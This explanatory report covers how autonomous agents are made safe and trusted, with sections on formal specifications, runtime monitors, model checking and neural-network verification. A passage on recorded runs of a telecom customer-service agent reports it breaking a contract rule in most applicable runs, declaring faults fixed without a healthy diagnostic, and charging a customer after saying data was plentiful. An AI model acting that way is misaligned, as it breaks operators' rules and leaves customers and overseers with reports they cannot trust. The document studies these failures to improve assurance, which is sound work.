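# Safe and trusted autonomous agents: guaranteeing their behaviour and explaining their decisions

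## What it means to call an autonomous agent safe or trusted

An autonomous agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Engineers build such systems for places that people cannot easily reach, such as the deep sea, and for situations that change too fast for a human operator, such as collision avoidance between unmanned aircraft. Since nobody checks each action, whoever deploys an agent needs another reason to rely on it. People usually express that reason by calling the agent "safe" or "trusted", but the two words mean different things.

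A driverless car, the most familiar autonomous agent, reads its cameras and other sensors many times a second, and steers and brakes accordingly. Programmers can build the decision-maker of a robot that searches a collapsed building for survivors quite differently, as a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) defines beliefs as the agent's information about itself and its environment, desires as its long-term goals, and intentions as the goals it is actively pursuing. A belief is a stored statement, such as "room 4 is unsearched", and it may be wrong. Programmers supply plans that connect beliefs, desires and intentions. One plan might be to enter room 4 if the goal is to search the building and the robot believes that the room is unsearched and its floor is sound.

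The remaining example is an agent without a body. An online shop connects a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text, to its order database and payment system, and lets it handle refunds. This is an LLM agent, in which a language model chooses the actions, mostly calls to software tools. People usually give such agents their goals in ordinary language, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists help with complaints and refunds among their uses.

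### Two definitions

King's College London, with Imperial College London, leads the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI. The centre's web page *Training the next generation of experts* calls an AI system safe when "we can provide some assurance about the correctness of its behaviour", and trustworthy when an ordinary user's confidence in it, and in how it reaches decisions, would be "well-placed".

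"Well-placed" matters because it requires people's confidence to be justified by something in the system. The launch announcement, King's College London's *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI* (2019), omits the word and requires only that people can have confidence in the decisions. By that definition, a soothing tone and an attractive screen could be enough to make a system trusted.

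In *Reimagining AI Futures*, the centre's director, Elizabeth Black, defines both terms more strictly than the centre does. She uses "safe" to mean that there are formal, technical guarantees that a system will behave as intended and violate no safety constraints. A good test record would presumably be enough to meet the centre's standard of "some assurance". Her definition of "trusted" also covers the system's impact on society and requires that the system can explain its decisions to people of all backgrounds.

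### What a guarantee contains

A guarantee is a conclusion that a specification holds, given stated assumptions about the agent and its environment. The specification is a precise statement of what the agent must or must not do. A guarantee also needs a method for reaching the conclusion from the assumptions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same parts under other names: a safety specification, a "world model" that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a verifier that produces a certificate others can audit.

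Readers of a guarantee most easily overlook its assumptions. Dennis and colleagues prove that the search robot believes at every moment that nothing bad happens, written □**B**¬bad, where □ means "at every future moment", **B** means "the agent believes" and ¬ means "not". This is deliberately narrower than proving □¬bad, that nothing bad ever happens. If a sensor reports a rotten floor as sound, the robot can fall through it and the theorem remains true. They accept this because a proof about the real world would need a model of it, and the simplifications inside such a model tend to be easy to miss. Their guarantee covers the agent's decisions, and engineers must analyse the sensors and motors separately.

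Guarantees also differ in strength. The strongest is a proof that covers every case in a model of the system, though it doesn't cover anything the model leaves out. A model checker is a program that searches every state the model can reach. For the search robot, it can try all combinations of sensor reports and confirm that no run breaks the specification.

Engineers can instead enforce a rule at each step with a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks each proposed action against the specification and can block it. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) gives a clear example from 456 recorded runs of a telecom customer-service agent, in which a second language model played the customer. (The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 model that current ones have long overtaken, so the failure rates are mostly of historical interest.)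 One rule forbade the agent to restore a phone line once the record showed that the contract had ended. The agent broke this rule in 30 of the 32 runs where it applied. The benchmark scored 22 of those 30 runs as successes because it checked only the outcome.

Huang then replayed the recorded restorations against a monitor for this one rule, and it rejected all 30. If a deployment sends every such call through the monitor, the rule always holds, whatever the model outputs. But the monitor relies on the company's records, so it misses any contract that has ended without anyone recording it. A monitor of this kind can also only block actions, so it can stop a forbidden restoration but cannot force the agent to run a diagnostic after a repair.

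The weakest guarantee is an estimate from data, typically of the form "the probability that a run breaks the specification is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ". Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without its test driver intervening, from which one may conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. The confidence in that conclusion is only 63%, because a car with a true rate of one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of a clean record if failures occur independently. For 95% confidence, the same record supports a limit of about three failures per million miles. This limit holds only while driving conditions resemble those of the test, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them.

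This ordering ranks only how firmly a conclusion follows, and a firm conclusion about a trivial rule may be worth less than a rough estimate of how often people get hurt. Assurances of different strengths also can't be freely combined. Huang's monitor establishes one rule only for a deployment that includes the monitor, not for the same agent without it. *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (Tzitzikas, Ntarmos and colleagues, 2026), written by participants in a November 2026 summit in Crete, sensibly proposes that each capability of an agent should come with a statement of its level of assurance and its limits.

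### Trust and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's expectation that an agent will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. Much later work adopts this definition. The paper distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. An operator may trust an autopilot but not use it because they don't have time to switch it on.

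People can trust a system more or less than its capabilities justify, and both cause problems. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that would have helped them. Lee and See call a person's trust calibrated when it matches the system's capabilities.

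Trustworthiness is a property of the system. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines it relative to a "contract", an explicit expectation of what the system will do. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep that contract. A car might be trustworthy to the contract "drive on a dry motorway" but not to "drive in snow". Trust and trustworthiness can exist separately, because people trust some systems that are not trustworthy and ignore some that are.

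Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted if it results from the system's trustworthiness. They propose testing this by changing how capable the system is and checking whether people's trust changes too. If the shop replaces its refund agent with a worse one without telling customers, and they remain just as confident because the chat window looks the same, their trust was unwarranted even when the original agent served them well. Trust can therefore match a system's capability by luck. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also notes that appropriate trust need not be warranted.

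Once an agent is in use, it matters most which of its decisions people accept. Trust is well placed when people rely on the agent where it is reliable and not where it is unreliable. Knowing the agent's average accuracy is not enough to achieve this. A clerk who knows that 95% of the agent's proposed refunds are correct, and so approves them all, has an accurate opinion of the agent but still approves every wrong refund. To do better, the clerk needs some sign of which cases are doubtful, and experiments must test whether explanations provide it.

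### Why the claims come apart

Suppose the shop's monitor blocks every refund above £200. The agent is then safe with respect to that limit, whatever goes on inside the language model, and nobody needs to understand the model to confirm that the limit holds. But the agent is still opaque, and a customer whose claim it turns down may get no usable reason and have nothing to contest.

The sources differ on whether anyone can properly trust such an agent. Black's definition rules it out because it requires a trusted system to be able to explain itself. Jacovi and colleagues allow two kinds of warranted trust. Trust is intrinsic when a person understands how the system really reasons and finds that this matches their idea of good reasoning, as when a doctor cites respectable studies. It is extrinsic when it rests on a record of results, such as a doctor's long history of correct diagnoses. The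 shop's owner, who sees thousands of cases, can rely on such a record, but it offers much less to a customer who sees one. Coleman, Baldridge and Demanuele make a related point about policy in *The terminology of AI regulation*, where they argue that safety mechanisms alone will not produce trust because it varies with the relationship and the stakes.

The reverse case, an articulate but unsafe agent, is more worrying for language models because they are best at fluency. A plan can read well and still have the agent access a customer's data before checking the customer's identity, an ordering error that Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) mention in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*. In Huang's recordings, the agent declared the fault fixed in 112 of the 456 runs although no healthy diagnostic had followed its last change. Some of those declarations may have been true, but the customer had no way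 to tell which.

### Symbolic, learned and hybrid agents

The search robot is a symbolic agent, meaning that its beliefs and rules are explicit statements that a person can read and a program can check. If it turns back at a doorway, an engineer can look up the belief ("floor unsound") and the plan that applied. These statements support both claims, because a model checker can search them for violations and engineers can quote them in an explanation. Black and her centre base their case for symbolic methods mainly on this point. The centre exists to teach those methods and can be expected to favour them, but the technical point stands. Tzitzikas and colleagues observe that model checking gives strong guarantees for systems with explicit models and that LLM agents lack such models. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of LLM agents and found no system that gives a formally grounded guarantee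 for a whole task.

The case for learned systems, which acquire their behaviour from data, is that much of what agents must do has resisted explicit rules. Nobody has written adequate rules for picking out a pedestrian from the pixels of a rainy street or making sense of a rambling complaint. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, cite perception as a task that is hard to handle with symbols alone. They add that most BDI systems use plans fixed in advance, so a robot gets stuck when it meets a situation that no plan covers. Readable rules also have limits because, as Jacovi and colleagues note, a layperson gains little from even a simple, transparent model if they don't know what good reasoning in that field looks like.

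Hybrid agents are designed to keep the benefits of both. In a driverless car, learned components can recognise objects while explicit rules determine who gives way. In the refund agent, the language model could read the complaint and record the belief "item arrived broken", after which written rules determine whether to pay. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes giving the language model a larger role, in which it both updates the beliefs and selects the intentions, inside a BDI structure that keeps the behaviour explainable. That structure also has natural places for checks. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) proposes a filter that candidate goals must pass before becoming intentions, which might include approval by a person, and a monitor that tracks whether circumstances still support the plan.

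The guarantees a hybrid agent gains depend on which decisions are left to the language model and which to the rules. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recognises that guarantees can apply to only some modules of a system. A proof about the refund rules takes the agent's beliefs as given, so if the language model misreads the complaint, the rules will approve the wrong refund even though the proof is correct. If the model may also invent new plans, a proof about the old plans no longer covers what the agent does.

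### Safety as acceptable risk

A more basic objection is that safety should not be defined as compliance with a specification. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Avoiding all harm is rarely feasible, so safety depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, and on whether the people affected accept it. Engineers can estimate likelihood and severity, though Habli warns that these depend on uncertainties that are hard to quantify. Whether the risk is acceptable is a social judgement. Habli also points to the gap between what people intend when they deploy a system and the specification its developers work from. This gap widens when developers avoid naming a specific purpose, as they often do with general-purpose language models.

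Huang's recordings support the objection in both directions. In 452 of the 456 runs, the agent broke a formatting rule against mixing prose and a tool call in one message, and it is hard to see whom that harmed. In one run, it broke none of the nineteen more substantial rules, but it checked the customer's data allowance twice, wrote that there was plenty left, and then charged the customer $2 for more.

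Defenders of specifications can reply, in part, that systems engineers already separate verification, which is checking whether they built the system right, from validation, which is checking whether they built the right system. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses those words. Guarantees are part of verification, while a bad specification is a failure of validation that better specifications can reduce. Dalrymple and colleagues go further and want the specification to encode society's criteria for risk, ideally after collective deliberation.

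Habli's definition is closer to what a passenger or a patient means by "safe", but it doesn't give engineers a property they can check with a tool. The two definitions are compatible if a guarantee counts only as evidence of safety, to be weighed with other evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Mathematics will never cover all of that argument. For example, a pedestrian bears some of the risk of a driverless car without the benefit of riding in it, and a proof about the car's rules cannot settle whether that is acceptable.

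## Stating precisely what the agent must not do

Every guarantee depends on a specification. Specification writers usually start from domain rules, which are the rules of the setting in ordinary language, such as traffic law or an airline's cancellation policy. Legislators and managers write these rules for people, who fill in whatever the text leaves out. A model checker cannot do this, so if the specification omits something, the checker may find no violation in an unsafe plan. Dantas and colleagues warn that this result gives false assurance.

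To write a specification, the engineer chooses facts that the agent can observe, writes the rule in terms of those facts, lists the exceptions, and then tests the result on example traces. A trace is the ordered record of what the agent observed and did in one run.

### A worked example

Consider the rule that a car which has stopped for a school bus stays stopped until the bus's signals go off, which driverless cars have broken on public roads. Two facts are enough to state it: *stopped* (the car is stationary) and *signals* (the bus has its signals on). Each is either true or false at every step of a trace. In linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about how facts change over time, the rule becomes:

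□((stopped ∧ signals) → (stopped **U** ¬signals))

As in the search robot's theorem, □ means "always" (from the present step on) and ¬ means "not". The symbol ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". An "if … then" statement is false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false. **U** means "until". A **U** B is true if B is true now or at some later step, and A is true at every step before that.

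| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing trace: signals | on | on | on | off | off |
| Passing trace: car | moving | stopped | stopped | stopped | moving |
| Failing trace: signals | on | on | on | on | off |
| Failing trace: car | moving | stopped | stopped | moving | moving |

In the passing trace, the "if" part is true at steps 2 and 3. The signals turn off at step 4 and the car stays still until then, so the "then" part is also true at those steps. At the remaining steps the "if" part is false, so the "if … then" statement is true automatically. In the failing trace, the signals stay on until step 5 but the car moves at step 4, so the "if … then" statement is false at step 2. This makes the formula false for the whole trace.

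Now suppose that a police officer arrives at step 4 of the failing trace and waves the car on. The car has done nothing wrong, yet the formula still counts a violation. The obvious repair is to add a fact, *waved*, and apply the rule only when no officer is waving:

□((stopped ∧ signals ∧ ¬waved) → (stopped **U** ¬signals))

This reads well, but it fails on the same trace. Nobody is waving at step 2, so the "if" part is true there, and the car must then wait for the signals whatever the officer does later. The exception belongs in the "until" part (∨ means "or"):

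□((stopped ∧ signals) → (stopped **U** (¬signals ∨ waved)))

The trace now passes with the officer and still fails without one.

A larger gap is that a car that drives past the bus without ever stopping satisfies all three formulas, because their "if" part is never true. The specification needs a companion rule, perhaps □(signals → ¬passing), where *passing* means the car is alongside the bus. That rule also needs the officer exception, but here the exception must continue after the gesture ends, since the officer may lower an arm before the car is clear of the bus. Example traces reveal such gaps only if somebody thinks of the right examples, and no test can show that the list of exceptions is complete.

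### Safety and liveness

Another fault in the formulas above is that A **U** B is true only if B eventually happens. If the bus's signals jam on, a car that waits behind it forever breaks the rule, even though the rule was meant to make it wait. A waiting car also breaks the rule if the recording ends while the signals are still on. Engineers can avoid this with a "weak until", written **W**, which is also true if A stays true to the end.

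With **W**, the bus rule is a safety property. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) describes this kind of property as "something bad never happens". A violation always occurs at a definite step, and nothing the agent does afterwards can undo it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. No finite recording can refute a pure liveness property, because the good thing may still happen after the recording ends.

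An agent that does nothing satisfies many safety properties. A car that parks behind the bus and never moves cannot break the weak-until rule, because only moving off would violate it. A refund agent that rejects every claim never pays an ineligible one. To exclude the parked car, the specification needs a liveness property such as □((stopped ∧ ¬signals) → ◇¬stopped), where ◇ means "now or at some later step".

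That formula is too strong, because the car cannot move if traffic blocks the road. Specifications commonly deal with this by stating an assumption and a guarantee, a pattern that Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) describe in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, the report of a workshop of robotics and verification researchers. Here the assumption would be that the road ahead clears. The formula is also too weak, because a car that moves off after three hours satisfies it. Metric temporal logic, a version of LTL with clock times, can express a deadline such as "within ten seconds". A rule with a deadline is technically a safety property again, because an observer can see when the car misses the deadline.

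### Finding checkable facts

The school bus is an easy case because its signals are either on or off. Much of the law is vaguer. *SanDRA* (2025), which describes a system for checking driving decisions made by language models, gives the example of the German rule that the gap to the car in front must be large enough to stop safely if that car brakes suddenly. To make "large enough" precise, we need the reaction time *t*, the speeds *v* and *v*₀ of the following and leading cars, and their maximum decelerations *a* and *a*₀. When the leading car can brake harder, elementary mechanics gives a minimum gap of *vt* + *v*²/2*a* − *v*₀²/2*a*₀.

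If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, and the following car reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² while the lead car brakes at 10 m/s², the required gap is about 20 metres. If the engineer assumes that the following car can brake at only 6 m/s², the gap is 39 metres. The rule doesn't specify any of these numbers, so whoever chooses them partly decides how large a gap the law requires.

Other facts are missing because every driver knows them. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) uses rules that German courts have derived from the solid white line. One forbids drivers on a road with such a line to use the oncoming lane when overtaking. The rule does not state that the line separates opposing traffic, so a careless translation could easily ban all overtaking, even when the driver stays out of the oncoming lane.

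The engineer must also know which rules apply. According to Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, whether a left turn is legal may depend on the signals, the road markings and the right of way together, and the answer can differ between cities and change when a new law takes effect. They split Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and asked Qwen3-8B, a small language model, which of 227 categories of road situation each provision covered. The model found about 96% of the correct categories, but only 19% of those it proposed were correct. For instance, it tended to match any provision that mentioned traffic lights to intersections. After they trained it on labelled provisions, with a separate learned prompt for each category, 76% of its proposals were correct and it found nearly as many of the correct categories as before.

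### How accurately language models translate rules

Few people can write temporal logic, so researchers have tried using language models to translate natural language into it. Software immediately detects a translation that breaks the logic's grammar, but a grammatical translation with the wrong meaning is much harder to detect.

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models that write grammatical Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) also describe the right task. In PDDL, a user describes a starting situation and a goal, and a planning program looks for a route between them. The models received a file of available actions and an English description of the task. GPT-4o wrote grammatical PDDL 96.1% of the time, and 94.4% of its problems had a solution, but only 24.8% described the right task. The best model with extra training for the job reached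 34.2%. Many errors came from adding object types that the supplied file did not use, so not all were misreadings of the English.

Those figures are now out of date, although Dantas and colleagues still use them as evidence that specification is the bottleneck. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on about 60 Planetarium problems. GPT-5.5 described the right task at the first attempt in 93.2% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 96.7%, against 18.3% for the older and smaller GPT-4.1-mini. With up to two rounds of correction, Opus 4.7 got all of them right. This is a small sample of tidy puzzles about blocks, balls and tiles, so it is weak evidence of how well the same models would formalise a statute.

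How accurately language models translate English into temporal logic depends heavily on the test. On three academic benchmarks of short, regular formulas, *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports exact matches in 94.5% to 96.7% of cases with GPT-4o. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) used a much harder test in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*. They generated random formulas, some with nine levels of nested temporal operators, and turned them into English. Opus 4.7 recovered the meaning of 67.7% and GPT-5.5 of 62.8%, and accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex. Very few real rules are that complex, but Opus 4.7 scored only 48.4% on instructions for a robot moving between coloured regions, where it also had to work out which facts the words referred to.

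Newcomb and Ochoa's study is the closest to ordinary engineering. They took 15 requirements from real software documents, had six models translate each one into a formula five times, and judged all 450 formulas by hand. GPT 5.2 was right in 83% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 75%. All these models have successors, which probably do better.

Accuracy varied more between requirements than between models. Every model translated some requirements perfectly, but only 5 of 30 attempts succeeded on a rule that allowed manual override except under two special conditions. A typical wrong answer amounted to "if neither condition holds, override is permitted". This formula places no restriction on the system when one of the conditions does hold, so it never forbids override. The error is serious for agents because people phrase many rules as "allowed except when". The models also succeeded in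 only 8 of 30 attempts on a rule that only the person who starts a call may talk while the others listen, often formalising one half of the rule and omitting the other.

### Catching mistranslations

The easiest remedy is to have the model ask when a rule is ambiguous. Dantas and colleagues describe tools that do this, but report that errors persist with unfamiliar requirements. The model will ask only if it notices that something is unclear, and nothing in the wording of the school-bus rule suggests a police officer.

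Decomposition breaks the translation into smaller tasks. Zin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 first identify who must do what, under which conditions and with which exceptions, along with any unstated facts. It then described the scene in plain words, and finally wrote the rule in Prolog, a logic programming language. It got 75% of the rules right this way, compared with 60% when it translated directly with 19 examples to follow. The approach is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak because the test had only twenty rules, so the difference is three rules.

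Automatic checks are useful for grammar but much less useful for meaning. Rosa and colleagues put each PDDL problem through a parser, a planner, a plan validator and a second language-model call that compared it with the English description. All 59 of GPT-5.5's completed Planetarium problems eventually passed, including four that described the wrong task. In a separate hand check of 24 outputs, the language-model critic's verdict matched the human one only 13 times.

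That leaves human review, which is hard for people who cannot read the logic. Bayat and colleagues translate each formula back into English and ask the user to confirm it. They use fixed grammatical templates because a language model could hide a mistake in the translation. This check should catch a dropped clause but might well miss the faulty officer exception, which is translated as something like "always, if the car is stopped and the signals are on and no officer is waving, the car is stopped until the signals are off". Most people would accept that sentence. The trace in which the officer arrives late exposes the error immediately, so reviewers should see example traces as well as the translation. Newcomb and Ochoa recommend a tool that draws formulas as timelines, and advise checking every "if … then" with particular care.

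Some errors in requirements appear only when the physical machine runs. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for capturing space debris. Engineers wrote 20 requirements for it in a restricted form of English that software can convert to logic. Tests on physical hardware revealed gaps in requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation.

### Norms that resist formalisation

Farrell and colleagues want autonomous systems to respect ethical, social and cultural norms as well as technical requirements. Some of these norms are hard to formalise because they depend on judgements. An engineer can define *stopped* as a speed of zero, but no sensor reading corresponds to "inconsiderate". The system can check a proxy, such as a minimum distance from cyclists, but a car can keep that distance and still intimidate them.

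Other requirements do not fit LTL because an LTL formula applies to only one trace at a time. "Treat similar customers alike", for example, requires comparing refund decisions across traces. An engineer could formalise it in a logic that compares traces, but would still have to define "similar", and most of the disagreement is about that definition.

Legal rules also sometimes give way to more important ones, as when a driver crosses a solid line to avoid a child. According to the survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), early work used deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, to treat laws as duties that an agent may sometimes break with justification. This states the conflict precisely, but somebody must still decide which justifications are acceptable.

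Developers of language models often leave such norms in ordinary language. Constitutional AI, for example, is a training method that shapes a model's behaviour with a written list of principles, which can cover matters that nobody knows how to formalise. But Dantas and colleagues note that the principles may conflict, and that there is no way to prove that the model complies with any of them. A refund agent could reasonably use a formula for its payment limit and written guidance on courtesy, as long as its owner claims a guarantee only for the limit.

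## Proving how the agent will behave before it is used

Once engineers have a specification, they can try to prove before deployment that the agent satisfies it. They can already produce such proofs for small symbolic programs and small neural networks. Researchers disagree about whether the approach can extend to more general agents.

### Model checking a six-state robot

One part of the search robot's program decides whether to enter a room. The robot is waiting at the doorway, committed to entering, or inside. It also believes either that the floor is sound or that it is unsound, and a new sensor report can change that belief at any step. Together these give six states. The robot must never move into the room while it believes the floor is unsound.

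| State | Stage | Belief about the floor | What the program does | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | waiting | unsound | waits | 1, 2 |
| 2 | waiting | sound | commits to entering | 3, 4 |
| 3 | committed | sound | moves in | 5, 6 |
| 4 | committed | unsound | moves in | 5, 6 |
| 5 | inside | sound | searches and leaves | 1, 2 |
| 6 | inside | unsound | leaves | 1, 2 |

Each state has two possible successors because the next report may have either of two results. A model checker starts from state 1, lists its successors, then their successors, and records how it reached each new state. From state 1 it finds state 2, and from state 2 it finds states 3 and 4. In state 4 the program breaks the rule by moving the robot in although the robot believes the floor is unsound. The checker follows its records back to the start and outputs the run 1, 2, 4.

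This run is a counterexample. The robot waits, receives a report that the floor is sound, commits to entering, and then moves in despite a newer report that the floor is unsound. Testers could easily miss the fault, because it appears only if the report changes at that one step.

The repaired program cancels in state 4 and returns to waiting, so the next state is 1 or 2. When the checker searches again, it still reaches all six states, but the robot now moves in only from state 3, where it believes the floor is sound. The search stops when it finds no new states. The result covers runs of any length, because even an endless run visits only these six states.

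State 6 is still reachable, because a bad report may arrive when the robot is already inside. This doesn't break the rule, which restricts only entering. If the engineer had instead written "never be inside while believing that the floor is unsound", no program that ever enters a room could satisfy that rule.

For a liveness property, such as "the robot eventually enters", a counterexample is a loop that the robot can repeat forever. In the simplest loop, the robot stays in state 1 because every report is bad. If the engineer rules this out by assuming that good reports keep arriving, the checker finds the loop 2, 4, 2, 4, in which good and bad reports alternate and the robot cancels every time. Proving the property requires the stronger assumption that two good reports eventually arrive in a row. Model checking is useful partly because it exposes such assumptions.

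Its main weakness is that each additional yes-or-no fact can double the number of states. Forty such facts allow about a trillion combinations.

### Checking a BDI agent's own program

In ordinary model checking, an engineer writes a model of the program, which may differ from the program itself. Dennis and colleagues avoid this problem with Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), a model checker that runs the agent's actual code. AJPF uses a modified version of the software that executes Java programs. This version can return to any earlier choice and try the alternative.

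They leave the sensors and motors out of the search. In their satellite controller, an intermediate layer of software turns continuous measurements, such as a fuel pressure of 65.3, into beliefs, such as "this thruster is broken". For verification, they replace this layer and everything below it with a small program that supplies beliefs at random after each action. AJPF then explores every combination of beliefs the program could supply, so the result doesn't depend on a theory of how thrusters fail.

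The satellite flies in low Earth orbit, where a ground station can contact it for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass. It must take the middle position in a line of satellites, and each of its thrusters has a spare fuel line. Dennis and colleagues proved that, if the satellite receives a route when it asks for one, it eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken. The check covered 16,609 states and took 1 hour, 18 minutes and 42 seconds on a laptop.

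They also proved that the satellite eventually believes it is in position despite a thruster failure, assuming that its routes work and that switching fuel lines always fixes the thruster. The proof took about seven minutes and covered 2,890 states, but they let only one of the three thrusters fail because the full problem was too large. Model checking exposed faults that simulation and testing had missed. For example, the original program had no plan for a thruster that broke again after a successful repair.

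Their cruise-control agent is the clearest example of what such a proof establishes. They proved □(**A** accelerate → **B** safe), where **A** means "the agent performs this action". This means that the agent never chooses to accelerate unless it believes that it is a safe distance behind the car in front. As with the search robot, that belief may be wrong, here because of a faulty radar.

Showing that real cars will not collide takes two more steps. The first is a proof that cars which keep the calculated distance do not collide, which Loos and colleagues had already produced for a mathematical model of motorway traffic. The second is evidence that the car measures the distance correctly, as Dennis and colleagues assume it does. Dividing the work this way makes it clear which part of the argument depends on the radar.

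Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, applied the method to convoys in which a person drives the first vehicle and the others follow automatically. They proved, among other properties, that a vehicle never starts changing lane to join the convoy unless it believes the leader has agreed. Verifying one vehicle's agent took around 12 hours. AJPF could not handle a whole convoy, so they checked the convoy's timing on a simplified model they built by hand.

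AJPF's limits also affected the agent's design. The tool could not verify any property when the agent included procedures for keeping the convoy safe during message delays and for dissolving it when the delay was too serious. Kamali and colleagues therefore omitted these procedures, so the agent they verified had no response to a foreseeable danger.

Researchers still recommend AJPF. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) favours BDI agents partly because AJPF can check the code the robot will run. The check happens before operation, so it doesn't slow the robot down.

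### Verifying the ACAS Xu networks

A neural network has no readable plans or beliefs, so verification has to work directly on its arithmetic. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes. Because the table might be too large for certified aircraft hardware, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in less than three megabytes.

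Each network has 300 internal units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It receives the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), two angles and two speeds. It scores five options: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. The system chooses the option with the lowest score.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of these networks. One is that if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network does not choose "clear of conflict". They made "directly ahead and approaching" precise with these inequalities:

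- 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, where ρ is the distance in feet
- −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, where θ is the direction of the intruder in radians, with 0 straight ahead
- ψ ≥ 3.10, where ψ is the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, with π directly opposite
- *v*ₒwₙ ≥ 980 and *v*ᵢₙₜ ≥ 960, the speeds of the aircraft and the intruder in feet per second

For all inputs in this region, the score for "clear of conflict" must not be the lowest of the five.

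The region contains too many inputs to try one by one, so the verifier uses the network's structure. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. This function, max(0, *x*), is called a ReLU.

A tiny network shows how a proof can work. Its one input *x* is between −1 and 1, and its output is max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*). We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, but adding these limits only proves that the output is at most 2. So we split the problem at zero. If *x* is positive or zero, the second term is zero and the output is *x*. If *x* is negative, the first term is zero and the output is −*x*. The output is at most 1 in both cases.

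With 300 units, there could be up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Katz and colleagues avoid most of them by delaying the splits into cases. Their algorithm uses a standard method for solving linear inequalities to look for an input that violates the property. It temporarily lets a unit's output be inconsistent with its input, tries to repair the inconsistency, and splits the problem only if repeated repairs fail. If it exhausts all cases without finding a violation, the property holds.

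The property about an approaching intruder held on all 42 networks tested, which took nearly eight hours in total. Another property requires the network to repeat its previous advice or choose "clear of conflict" when the aircraft are far apart vertically and that advice was a weak left turn. After about 11 hours, the algorithm found an input that violated this property, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The algorithm ran out of time before it could decide a third property, that one network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large.

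### Rounding errors

Computers usually round the numbers in long calculations, and a verifier that ignores the rounding can reach a wrong conclusion. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic for speed and monitored the accumulated error, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct answer. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that the problem arises in practice, using an efficient method to find inputs that disprove a verifier's claim that a network is robust, meaning that small changes to an input cannot change the network's answer.

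The problem persists in current tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance. One tool could therefore prove a property while another "disproved" it, and both answers could count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy the original limits exactly, but results extremely close to a boundary may still depend on the software that runs the network. Such errors probably matter most when an attacker is searching for them.

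### Adding the aircraft to the proof

The property about an approaching intruder shows only that the network advises a turn. The turn may come too late, or the network may reverse its advice one second later. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore analysed the networks together with the motion of both aircraft. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favour the system.

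The analysis started from every situation in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, which counts as a near mid-air collision. It then worked backwards, one second at a time, to check whether an encounter that began outside the system's range could end in one of these situations. To keep the number of cases finite, it rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks.

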